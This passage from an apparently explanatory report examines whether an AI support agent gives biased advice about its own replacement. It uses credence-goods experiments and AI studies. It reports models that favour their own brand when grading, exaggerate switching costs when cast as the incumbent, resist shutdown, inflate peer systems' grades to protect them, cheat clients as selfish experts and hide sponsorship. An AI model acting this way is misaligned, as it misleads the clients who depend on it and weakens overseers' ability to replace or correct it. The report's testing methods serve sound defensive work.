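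Older models behaved similarly. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with prompts designed to provoke manipulative behaviour and found that 29% of answers favoured the maker's brand. The figure was 1% for Mistral 7B and 64% for GPT-4.

### Rating work that carries the model's name

A client may also ask its incumbent to rate proposals or products, some of which are built on the incumbent's own model. Lehr and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, posing as executives who wanted advice on security software, a hospital chatbot and a job applicant. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave an average rating of 5.74 out of 7 to security software built on GPT and 5.62 to the same software built on Gemini. When told that it was Gemini, it gave the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88.

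The differences were small on the rating scale but consistent. Across all these tests, the ratings favoured the option that matched the model's assigned identity 65.6% of the time. A bias of a tenth of a point will not lift a bad product above a good one, but it could change which of two similar products is rated higher.

Tests of newer models have found less self-preference. For *Structured but Fragile* (2026), researchers had several models score plans for defending computer networks, then switched the names of the models credited with the plans. Claude, for example, saw ChatGPT's plan labeled as Claude's. On average, the scores did not change. *The Quiet Bundling* also found no meaningful sign that either coding agent gave higher scores to code labeled with its own company's name. But a model that scores fairly may still set up an unfair comparison. When the researchers asked the same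 agents to design an evaluation system and choose the judge, both almost always chose themselves unless the prompt listed other options.

Anthropic publishes its own measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether models give a transcript higher marks when told that Claude wrote it. The bias was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and clearer for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later card, reports that Mythos 5.1 favored Claude models more than Mythos 5 did when grading.

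These results also affect how far anyone can rely on system cards. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* objects that the AI evaluators behind them come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. For Mythos 5.1, Claude Mythos 5 both ran the automated audit and judged the results.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest self-preservation rates in the two-role benchmark, but it favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's more than newer Claude models did. Whether a model accepts replacement and whether it grades its own side fairly seem to be separate behaviours, so a vendor's good results on one don't show that its model is safe on the other.

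### Bad news about the vendor

An incumbent's report may also have to cover its vendor's conduct, such as security failures or poor customer service. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models treat their own makers more leniently. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models from those companies 25 kinds of question about the stories. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

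The analysis measured how much more lenient a company's models were towards that company, after removing the effects of how bad each story was and how positive each model was in general. A score of 1 would mean that models were entirely favourable to their own company and entirely unfavourable to the others, and 0 would mean equal treatment.

| Company | Leniency towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
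| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No evidence of any |

In one of the stories, a customer had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem. When a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 how to change their dealings with the company as a result, it answered, "Keep your subscription." Finke and Casper chose this as an extreme example. The average effect is far too small for an individual client to notice in a single conversation, and detecting it would take a large statistical test.

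For all four companies with a significant effect, the newest model was the least lenient. This may be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognizing tests. Finke and Casper also cannot say whether the companies intended the leniency, caused it by accident, or trained models that came to protect their maker's reputation as a means to some other goal.

Models' leniency towards their own developers did not match their self-preservation rates. Alibaba's models showed no leniency towards Alibaba, yet Qwen3-30B Instruct had one of the highest self-preservation rates. Anthropic's models were slightly lenient towards Anthropic and had the lowest rates. A client that tests its incumbent model for loyalty to the vendor will therefore learn little about whether the model exaggerates the case for keeping itself.

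### Protecting other AI systems

The bias can extend to other systems. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers asked eight models to assess or manage another AI system that faced shutdown. The instructions didn't tell the models to protect it, but all eight sometimes did, for example by inflating its grades. They protected it more often when the records described it as cooperative. Models also resisted their own shutdown more when another system was present, which could matter to a client whose incumbent works alongside other agents.

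The researchers do not know the cause. Kahn reports that the possible explanations they are considering include role-play, patterns in the training data and an overly broad idea of harm. The prompts in these experiments did not stress the importance of the task, unlike those in the earlier shutdown experiments.

Loyalty to other AI systems in particular seems unlikely to explain the models' behavior. A later replication confirmed the main effect in five of the models. In four of them, the replicators also replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment, and kept the record of past cooperation the same. The models protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI system. This suggests that the models are generally reluctant to give an assessment that will get a person or an AI system removed. A client that asked a second AI system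 to assess the first would have to allow for this reluctance.

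## Liability, payment terms and reputation

In laboratory markets for expert services, only liability has reliably made the market work, whether the experts were people or AI models. Liability is hard to apply to replacement advice because someone has to prove that the client should have switched. Payment terms and reputation avoid that problem, but they act on the vendor, whose interests are only one possible source of the incumbent's bias.

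### Students as experts and clients

Dulleck and colleagues tested the standard model in 2011 on 936 students, who played for money in groups of four experts and four clients. The market used the values and costs from the earlier numerical example and lasted 16 rounds. The researchers switched liability, verifiability, competition and reputation on or off independently, giving 16 versions of the market. The table shows the four versions without competition or reputation, in which the software paired each client with one expert per round.

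| Rule | Clients who bought | Share of possible gain achieved | Large problems undertreated | Client's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 1.00 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 1.06 |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 2.12 |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | 2.37 |

The standard model predicts no trade in the version without rules and the full gains from trade in the other three. Results with liability came close to that prediction, but verifiability made no significant difference. Without liability, clients earned less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out of the market.

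Undertreatment caused most of the harm. Experts overtreated at most 6% of small problems. They overcharged often, in 75% of the possible cases under liability, but this cost clients little because the experts' two prices were usually close together. Clients also paid more under liability, about 7.8 on average compared with 7.1 with no rules.

In the market without rules, 27% of experts supplied the right service in every round, and about as many always supplied the small service at the price of the large one. Clients reacted to cheating they could detect. After an expert solved their problem, 57% bought again in the next round, compared with 32% after undertreatment.

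Competition lowered prices by about 2 and brought most clients into the market, but without rules it did not make experts more honest. Experts undertreated 73% of large problems, and the market produced only 13% of the possible gain. With both competition and liability, it produced 92%.

Reputation, meaning here that clients could recognize experts they had met before, had even less effect. When it was added without rules or competition, the share of clients who bought rose from 45% to 63% and overcharging fell, but experts undertreated as often as before. Clients' average earnings fell from 1.00 to 0.75, though the difference was not statistically significant. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may have made clients too trusting.

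### Why verifiability failed

In theory, verifiability works because experts post equal markups to show that they have no reason to cheat. The students posted equal markups only about 4% of the time. They most often charged 6 for the small service and 8 for the large one. At these prices, the expert profits from undertreatment because the markup is 4 on the small service and 2 on the large one. The prices still look fair because an honest expert's client would gain the same amounts.

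Equal markups did not guarantee honesty either, since experts who posted them overtreated 40% of small problems. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, an expert earns 2 from either service, while a client with a small problem gains 6 from the small service and 2 from the large one. An expert who dislikes earning less than the client can therefore make their gains equal, without earning any less, by supplying the large service.

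*How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck, 2015) tested this explanation on another 128 students. The software now set the prices, sometimes with equal markups and sometimes with a small reward for choosing one of the services, so that the experts' choices would show what they cared about. Fewer than a quarter behaved as the standard model assumes, maximizing their own earnings and helping the client when they had nothing to lose. Most of the others wanted either to increase the combined earnings or to make them equal, and a few were spiteful.

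The effect of such differences in motive depends on the rule. Unusual motives can only improve behaviour when there are no rules, because the model already predicts the worst. With equal markups the model predicts the best behaviour, so unusual motives can only make it worse, and experts lose no money by acting on them. Liability leaves little room for change in either direction, because it forbids undertreatment and gives experts no reason to overtreat.

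An incumbent AI system earns nothing from either recommendation, so it is always in the position of the equal-markup expert. Even a slight bias towards one answer can therefore decide what it recommends.

### AI models as experts

Erlei ran the same market for a single round with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, playing both experts and clients. Erlei told some experts to maximize only their own payoff, told others to care about fairness or about the combined payoff, and gave the rest no objective. In 40 simulated markets for each combination of rule and objective, AI clients approached an expert only when liability applied, and then every client did.

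The clients' caution was mostly justified. Experts instructed to be selfish cheated whenever the rules allowed it, and those given no objective cheated too. Experts told to maximize the combined payoff were honest under verifiability, but clients could not see their instructions and avoided them too.

Erlei also recruited about 600 people online, half to play experts and half to play clients. Their markets reached 61% of the maximum possible income without rules, 65% with verifiability and 84% with liability. These percentages can't be compared with the students' results, because Erlei includes what clients earn by staying out, while Dulleck and colleagues subtract it. Roughly 30% of the human experts intended to cheat at least one client, so most were more honest than the AI experts given selfish instructions or no instructions.

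In a third set of markets, human clients faced AI experts that all had selfish instructions. Without rules, total income fell to about 38% of the maximum, but with liability it stayed at 83% to 84%. Liability therefore offset the effect of the model's dishonesty on total income, though in two of three versions the AI experts charged so much that they earned more than twice as much as human experts.

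In one version of this experiment, Erlei gave the model data on 300 choices by human clients. Under verifiability, the model then posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave it the same markup on the small and large services. Two-thirds of clients approached an expert, the same share as in the human market. The model supplied the small service to all of them, including those with large problems, although the large service would have earned it the same profit. Neither the equal markups nor its instructions, which mentioned only its own payoff, gave it a reason to choose the service the client needed.

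### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

Erlei and Meub repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1 and added markets that lasted 16 rounds. In a single round without rules, clients again stayed out of the market unless experts were instructed to maximize the combined payoff. Those experts charged so little that they lost money. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and clients entered. With selfish experts and no rules, almost every client was buying by the fourth round.

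Experts with selfish instructions tried to undertreat nearly every large problem from beginning to end, and so did most experts given no objective. AI clients looked mainly at prices rather than the incentives that markups gave experts, and they kept buying from experts who cheated them.

In half of these markets, clients could recognize individual experts from round to round. This reduced intended undertreatment by about 6 percentage points among experts without rules or an objective. Among selfish experts, the difference was less than half a point. Recognition had a larger effect on income, but raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. The table gives the total income of all eight players over 16 rounds, out of a possible 384.

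| Rule | Experts' instructions | Clients cannot recognize experts | Clients can recognize experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Maximize own payoff | 244 | 155 |
| None | No objective | 234 | 322 |
| Verifiability | Maximize own payoff | 158 | 201 |
| Verifiability | No objective | 129 | 242 |

In the first row, clients who could recognize the experts earned 55 in total, but they would have earned 102 by never buying anything. Each row is based on only 15 simulated markets per condition, and the reversal between the first two rows is hard to explain by any general effect of reputation.

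These experiments show that instructions mattered more than the market's rules. GPT-5.1 rarely undertreated anybody when told to care about fairness or the combined payoff. The results do not show how often a real incumbent would give bad advice, because none of the experts was advising on its own replacement. Even the experts without an objective were told to play a participant and "find a strategy to play this game", which may encourage a model to try to win.

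### Who would pay for bad advice

In all these experiments, liability meant that the software prevented experts from undertreating. A client that relies on an incumbent's advice would have to notice undertreatment, sue and collect damages, none of which clients in the experiments had to do.

An AI system owns nothing and cannot be sued, so the vendor would have to pay any damages. But vendors often state in their contracts that the output may be wrong and that the client is responsible for checking it. They also commonly limit their total liability to about a year's fees and exclude liability for lost profits and savings.

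The support company pays $0.99 per resolved conversation for 12,000 resolutions a month, or about $143,000 a year. Its first-year loss from staying was $126,000, which would fall within a cap set at a year's fees. But the loss consists entirely of savings the company failed to make, so the exclusion would prevent it from recovering anything.

A client with enough bargaining power could negotiate a contract that makes the vendor liable for its agent's advice on replacement. Many vendors would probably respond by having the agent decline to give such advice. This would protect the client from bad advice, but it would also waste the incumbent's information about the client's settings and logs.

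### What a court would have to establish

Even if the contract makes the vendor liable, the support company would have to show that the $360,000 estimate was wrong, that the vendor was responsible for the error, and that an accurate estimate would have led to a better outcome.

The first step requires knowing what a migration that never took place would have cost. An expert witness could estimate this, but the vendor's witness would give a higher figure. If the company migrates two years later for $90,000, the vendor can reply that tools have improved in the meantime. The third step also requires knowing how the candidate would have performed with the company's customers during the years when it did not serve them.

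A cost estimate that is four times too high may still be an honest mistake, and the client cannot usefully question the model about its motives. A contract could avoid the question of intent by making the vendor liable for any estimate that exceeds the true cost by more than a set margin. The client would still have to prove the true cost.

Dulleck and colleagues point out that strict liability is difficult to apply even in medicine, where patients know whether they are in pain but cannot easily prove it. Outcomes also depend on what the client does, so a vendor could argue that a support agent resolved only 60% of conversations because the client's help articles were out of date.

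Liability could even increase the bias towards staying. Only a client that switches gets a bill to compare with the estimated switching cost, so low estimates are easier to prove wrong than high ones. If courts upheld one in five claims over low estimates and one in twenty over high ones, a vendor unsure of the true cost would be safer with a high estimate. Doctors face the opposite pressure, because patients can more easily prove that a doctor did too little than too much.

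A guarantee of results would be easier to enforce. The vendor could promise that its agent will resolve at least 70% of conversations, by a measure the client controls, and pay the client if it falls short. This is closer to liability in the laboratory sense, and nobody has to prove anything about the advice. But it would not help a client whose incumbent resolves 70% when a rival would resolve 85%, because the guarantee covers only the promised level.

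### How large the penalty would have to be

The difficulty of proof also determines how large a penalty must be. Suppose that keeping a client is worth $0.5 million to the vendor, and that a client who stays because of an exaggerated estimate can prove the exaggeration one time in twenty. Exaggeration then gains the vendor $0.5 million and costs it one-twentieth of the penalty on average. It stops paying only if

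penalty × 1/20 > $0.5 million,

so the penalty must exceed $10 million. In general, it must exceed the vendor's gain divided by the probability of proof. At one in a hundred, it would have to exceed $50 million.

A liability cap rules out such penalties. If this client paid $1 million a year and the contract capped damages at that amount, the vendor would be deterred only if clients could prove more than half of all exaggerations. Common-law courts may also refuse to enforce a contractual penalty out of proportion to the client's legitimate interests. Ordinary compensation is too small to deter the vendor when exaggeration is rarely proved. If the support company could recover its full $126,000 but proved its case one time in twenty, the vendor would expect to pay $6,300.

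The calculation assumes that the exaggeration decides whether the client stays. If it changes the decision only half the time, and is equally likely to be proven whether or not it does, the expected gain is $0.25 million and a penalty of just over $5 million is enough to deter it.

Very large penalties also punish honest vendors when courts make mistakes. If courts wrongly found exaggeration in one honest report in a hundred, a $10 million penalty would cost an honest vendor $100,000 per report on average. The vendor would have to charge for that risk or stop giving advice. Better evidence reduces both problems. If clients could prove half of all exaggerations, a penalty of just over $1 million would be enough. At the same error rate, the honest vendor's expected cost would fall to about $10,000 per report.

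### Paying the vendor the same either way

Equal markups would remove the vendor's reason to exaggerate, so nobody would need to prove exaggeration in court. The simplest attempt at this is a fixed fee for the advice, but it equalizes markups only if the adviser has no other stake in the decision. A vendor that charges $20,000 for a report on replacement gets that fee whatever the report recommends, but it still earns $0.5 million more if the client stays.

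The client would have to pay the vendor $0.5 million on leaving to make the vendor indifferent to the switch. In the earlier switching example, this exit payment would cut the client's gain from switching when migration is cheap from $0.6 million to $0.1 million, and its average gain from honest advice from $0.42 million to $0.07 million. The client would pay $0.35 million on average for honest advice worth only $0.18 million to it. If the vendor's profit from keeping the client were more than $0.6 million, a matching exit payment would stop the client from switching.

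The arrangement makes sense only if the vendor lowers its price in advance by about as much as it expects to collect on exit. Competing vendors might offer that discount when the client first signs, but the vendor has much less reason to offer it once the client depends on the system.

Many contracts include a penalty for leaving early, such as one year into a three-year term. The penalty narrows the difference between what the vendor earns if the client stays and what it earns if the client leaves, so the vendor has less reason to bias its advice toward staying. But it also makes leaving more expensive, so the client is less able to act on unbiased advice to switch.

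A milder version is to let the vendor sell exit assistance, meaning help with exporting records, documenting procedures and running both systems side by side. If the vendor made $50,000 from this, its gain from keeping the client would fall from $0.5 million to $0.45 million, and the penalty needed to deter exaggeration would fall from $10 million to $9 million. But a vendor that charges by the hour profits from a complicated exit, so it gains by overtreating clients who leave. A fixed price agreed at the start of the contract would prevent this.

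### The EU's limits on switching charges

European law, by contrast, reduces what a vendor can earn from a client's departure. The main rules are in the EU's Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). According to the news site PYMNTS, clients must be able to end a contract on no more than two months' notice, and the move must typically be complete within another 30 days. The rules apply broadly to software supplied as an online service, which probably includes a hosted support agent.

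Article 29, as reproduced in Prighter's *Switching between data processing services*, limits switching charges to the vendor's direct costs until 12 January 2027 and bans them from that date. The date still stood in early December 2026, but the law may still change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the Data Act*, 2025), and the Council of the EU announced in October 2026 that the member states had agreed a position on simplifying the EU's data rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

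The ban on switching charges does not cover standard service fees or early termination penalties, according to the legal definition quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The firm notes that the Act is unclear about which penalties are permissible. A recital quoted by another law firm, Hannes Snellman, requires penalties to be proportionate. The recital also provides for extra help that the client requests beyond the vendor's legal duties, so paid exit assistance remains possible. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* includes standard clauses for cloud contracts, but vendors do not have to adopt them.

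*EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists costs that remain after the ban. The client may need engineers to test and reconnect its applications, may pay two vendors during the transition, and may have to rebuild features that have no equivalent in the new system. A vendor can still pass on the cost of transferring data if the client keeps using both services in parallel. Such costs make up almost all of the support company's $90,000, so the ban would hardly change its decision. The incumbent could still exaggerate the items that are hardest to check.

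The ban also moves the vendor slightly further from equal markups. A vendor that could recover its costs broke even on the switching work, and from January it will do that work at a loss. If the work costs $10,000, keeping a $500,000 client becomes worth $510,000. This effect is small, and clients benefit from lower charges whether or not anybody advises them, but the ban doesn't make the incumbent's advice more honest.

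Nordqvist recommends an export test before a contract renewal to find the files, permissions, integrations and logs that need separate attention. The client could then replace part of the incumbent's estimate with its own observations.

### Why the model may not follow the vendor's incentives

Even a contract that made the vendor indifferent to whether its model is replaced would not directly change the model's advice. The vendor would have to rewrite the model's instructions or retrain it, and an indifferent vendor has no reason to pay to remove a bias it did not create.

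Liability is a stronger safeguard against biased models than equal markups, which only remove the vendor's reason to cheat. A vendor that must pay for exaggerated estimates loses money on a biased model whatever the cause of the bias, so it has a reason to test the model and correct it.

The client could tell the model that its vendor will earn the same whether or not the model is replaced. But a model that favours itself for other reasons may not change its advice, just as Erlei's selfish expert did not respond to its own equal markups.

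### An adviser in its last round

Reputation normally keeps an expert honest because a client who feels cheated will not come back, but this works only when the expert has future business to protect. Erlei and Meub explain why reputation should not matter in a market that everybody knows will end after 16 rounds. In the last round, experts have no future business to lose, so they cheat. Clients expect this whatever the expert did before, so honesty in round 15 earns nothing either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Real people do not follow this reasoning completely, as the honest students show, but the incentive to be honest weakens as the end approaches.

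An incumbent that would have to recommend its own replacement is in its last round with that client. Its position is worse than that of an expert in a laboratory experiment, because its advice affects whether there will be another round. The client leaves if the incumbent honestly recommends switching, but stays if it exaggerates the cost of switching, and probably never finds out. The prospect of future business therefore rewards exaggeration here, although it is supposed to reward honesty. Repeat business did not improve the diagnoses of the mechanics in Schneider's study either, even though they had no comparable reason to want a wrong diagnosis.

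The vendor has other clients, so its reputation still matters after this one leaves. If exaggerating gains the vendor $0.5 million from one client and becomes public one time in twenty, it is unprofitable when each exposure costs the vendor more than $10 million, the equivalent of 20 clients of the same size. A large vendor could lose that many clients after a scandal, but a small one may not have that many to lose.

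A vendor that serves all its clients with the same model also risks being caught by each of them. If it exaggerates to 100 clients and each has an independent one-in-twenty chance of proving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. One proven case may look like an honest mistake, but it gives other clients a reason to check their own reports. Proof that a mechanic cheated one customer is much weaker evidence about what other customers received.

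### Whether other clients could learn of bad advice

All of this depends on whether evidence of bad advice reaches other clients. In the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, clients knew only how an expert had treated them. The researchers leave open whether reputation would work better if everybody could see every expert's record. They cite earlier experiments on experience goods by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which reputation had an equally large effect whether buyers saw only their own history or everybody's. Cheating was always visible in those markets, but in a credence goods market, a client with a small problem cannot tell whether the expert would have undertreated a large one.

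Clients that accept an exaggerated estimate and stay don't find out that it was exaggerated, so they can't warn others and may even recommend the vendor. The evidence has to come from clients that switched despite the advice. In the earlier example, the incumbent warned 60 of 100 clients that their migration would be expensive, and 30 of those warnings were false. If one in ten of the warned clients switched anyway, six would learn the true cost, and about three of those would find that the warning was false.

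Three clients in a hundred may be enough to reveal a bias if they compare their experiences with the others'. The 40 clients that heard "cheap" all found this to be true. An adviser that made honest mistakes would probably err in both directions, so a pattern of false warnings without any false reassurance, which no single client could see, suggests a bias.

However, the six clients are not a random sample. Companies that ignored the warning may have had their own reasons to expect a cheap migration, so the warnings would look less accurate than they were. The vendor could make this objection even if its model was biased. Clients would need to record the estimate, the final bill and why they switched, but most have little reason to publish any of this once they have left.

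A public record also goes out of date when the vendor changes the model. GPT-5.1-Chat's successor had a self-preservation rate three times as high, so a good record for GPT-5.1-Chat would have misled a client that consulted its successor. Migrations take weeks or months, and clients need time afterwards to compare results. The vendor might replace a version before enough clients had reported on its advice.

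## Disclosure and direct checks on the advice

Telling clients about an adviser's conflict of interest often does little to protect them, and with human advisers it can make the advice worse. Clients can do more by testing the advice before they act on it. Unlike a surgeon or mechanic, an AI system can answer the same question many times, in different roles and with no memory of its earlier answers. Such tests show whether the advice depends on things that should not matter, but the client has to try the candidate replacement to learn whether the advice is right.

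### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah). But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can backfire. People generally discounted biased advice too little, even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosure also led advisers to exaggerate more. They felt the warning entitled them to exaggerate, an effect called moral licensing, and if they expected clients to discount their figures, they had a strategic reason to raise them.

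An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the support company's true migration cost is $90,000, and an adviser that doesn't disclose its conflict would estimate $180,000. A company unaware of the conflict would believe the estimate and still switch, because its limit is $216,000. If the adviser instead discloses the conflict and raises its estimate to $300,000, the company discounts that by a quarter to $225,000, which is still above its limit, so it stays with the incumbent.

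Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both mechanisms in further experiments. Other researchers have found that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable results apply outside the laboratory. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A client can ignore a known liar, but it is hard to know how much to discount an estimate that may be an honest mistake, and an incumbent's estimate usually may be one.

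In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who told clients about the values of jars of coins and had an interest in making one jar seem valuable. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can worsen a conflict of interest and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The support company has only one incumbent to ask, so it cannot rely on competition instead of disclosure.

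None of these findings shows how a disclosure affects an AI adviser. A client could test its own incumbent by requesting the estimate several times with an instruction to disclose the conflict first, and several times without it. With human advisers, disclosure can increase the pressure to follow advice even as it reduces trust. That added pressure is probably weaker with an AI support agent, because a manager has little reason to worry about offending it.

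### Labels on AI recommendations

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested disclosure with AI advisers and human buyers. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". In the last column of the table, participants who noticed no steering count as zero.

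| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

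The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the reduction was real, it removed only about 15% of the difference between the persuasive chatbot and the search page.

Participants who ignored the labels may have acted reasonably. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so a label did not indicate a worse book, and ignoring it left readers no worse off on average. A company that might lose $126,000 in a year has more reason to take a warning seriously, but it would still have to notice the steering. Fewer than one in four participants who faced an unlabelled persuasive chatbot reported any steering.

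Labels also suit advertisements better than advice. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) finds that AI companies mostly show ads in labelled units, separate from the assistant's answer. A support agent's report on its own replacement has no separate unit to label, because any bias is in the prose and the estimates.

A client also cannot count on the model to volunteer the information. In one test in *Just Ask for a Table*, users asked a travel assistant to book a particular flight. When ten open models brought up a sponsored alternative instead, they failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly in 72% of cases on average.

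### When clients can see the objective

Disclosure worked much better in one of Erlei's experiments, in which some of the 610 clients saw their adviser's objective and others did not. Human experts in the standard market could set prices and treat clients themselves or delegate both tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one version, the AI agent always maximized the expert's payoff. In another, experts who delegated chose the agent's objective, and a small majority chose one that took the client's payoff into account. These are the results without liability or verifiability.

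| AI agent's objective | Shown to clients? | Total income, share of maximum | Income per client | Income per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always selfish | Yes | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always selfish | No | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When experts had chosen the agents' objectives and clients could see them, the share of clients who picked a selfish agent fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who picked an agent that maximized the combined payoff rose from 20% to 58%. Hiding the objectives eliminated the gain, and experts then earned the most when every agent was selfish. The pattern was similar under verifiability, but disclosure made no significant difference under liability.

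A client with one incumbent is closer to the third row, where every AI agent is selfish and clients know it. Disclosure left total income almost unchanged there. It helped clients by driving them to human experts or out of the market, which protects them but does not get them honest advice from the AI agent. Disclosure would do more for a client that has not yet signed a contract, because the client could still choose a vendor whose agent has better instructions about advising on replacement.

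Clients in the experiment also knew that the stated objective was genuine, because the researchers showed them the instruction each expert had selected. The experts did not know that clients might see it, so they had no reason to choose an objective to impress them. Erlei warns that without regulation clients would probably dismiss such statements, since a selfish expert has no incentive to state its objective truthfully.

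### What would make a stated objective believable

A client that reads its incumbent's instructions needs to know that the model runs on them and follows them. The client can be sure that the model runs on them if it writes them itself, or if its contract lets an auditor compare them with those on the vendor's servers. Checking that the model follows them requires testing, because training can leave a bias that no instruction mentions. Even neutral instructions can cause bias, as Claude Code's description of an Anthropic tool apparently did.

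Some developers publish the objectives they set for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its "No other objectives" section forbids them to pursue self-preservation, evade shutdown, or pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the approved answer compares the plans and notes that the free one may be enough. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models cannot override these rules.

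The rules still let those businesses promote their own products. In another example, a shop called Acme tells its agent not to mention other stores unprompted and to steer customers who ask about them back to Acme's goods, without disparaging the competition. OpenAI treats an agent that follows these instructions as compliant. A vendor that built a support agent on an OpenAI model could write similar instructions about rival agents.

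A vendor might be able to instruct its AI system to give less objective advice about replacing it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that explicit instructions can override. OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT, but this promise does not bind other vendors.

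OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the specification. Training may lag behind the specification, accidentally teach conflicting behaviour, or have unintended effects in new situations. GPT-5.2-Chat's self-preservation rate of 61% is consistent with this. The company has released test scenarios for measuring compliance, which make its commitments easier to check.

According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Anthropic states that Claude will remain free of ads, that advertisers will not influence its answers, and that it will not insert unrequested third-party product placements. These promises concern other companies' products, whereas a client that asks Claude whether to replace it is asking about Anthropic's own product.

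### Putting the question in both roles

Before testing the incumbent, the client needs a written brief with the question, the client's requirements and the figures for both systems. The brief should not reveal which answer the manager hopes for. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, found that a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. A manager who calls migration a nightmare will probably get more reasons to keep the incumbent, whether or not the model is biased against its own replacement.

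To swap the roles, the client starts a session with no stored memory, tells the model that it is the system in use, and asks for a recommendation and a cost estimate. The client then repeats the request with the same figures in two new sessions, telling the model in one that it is the candidate replacement and in the other that it is an outside evaluator. If the vendor's product doesn't allow this, the client may be able to use the underlying model directly. When the client can test both, a bias that appears only in the product probably comes from the vendor's instructions or tools.

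When its role changes, a biased model changes its reasons as well as its recommendation. In tests by Migliarini and colleagues, models invented switching costs when cast as the incumbent, but called a small lead a "critical competitive advantage" when cast as the candidate to replace it.

Cost estimates are easier to compare than reasons. Suppose the support company's incumbent model estimates the cost of switching at $360,000 when answering as the incumbent, $70,000 as the candidate and $120,000 as an outsider. The company's limit of $216,000 lies between the first two figures, so the assigned role alone could decide whether it switches. If the first figure were $150,000, the model would still be biased, but every estimate would be below the limit and the company could switch without resolving the disagreement. Averaging the incumbent and candidate estimates gives $215,000, just under the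 limit, but this average is meaningless because the model may exaggerate by different amounts in the two roles.

The outsider's estimate is probably the best of the three, but it may be wrong. If the model has outdated information about the candidate, it will make the same mistake in every role.

### Hiding the product names

A client can test the advising model for brand bias by calling the two systems A and B and removing anything that identifies them. The client asks which system suits its needs, asks again with the letters and the order swapped, and then asks with the names restored. If restoring the names changes the recommendation but the facts are the same, the model is responding to the names.

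The order of the products needs changing too, as Chu and Hou's skincare tests show. A product's position in the list explained 6.5% of the variation in the models' rankings, its brand explained 1.2%, and ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4%. When products had identical specifications, brand broke the tie, and the one real brand always beat its invented rivals.

The client should also remove the vendors' marketing claims. When Chu and Hou added claims of authority, such as made-up clinical evidence, to the description of an invented brand, models preferred that brand to the real one in 73% of trials, even though the specifications were still identical. A support vendor's claim of "independently proven" results, made without evidence, could have a similar effect.

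Hiding the names also hides useful information, such as a vendor's record of outages. The method works better for comparing quality than for estimating migration costs, because estimating those costs requires identifying the system the client already uses. The model may also still recognize itself from the records.

### Repeating the question

A model's answers vary by chance, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence. The client should ask the question many times in each role, using a new session each time, and vary the wording and the order of the options.

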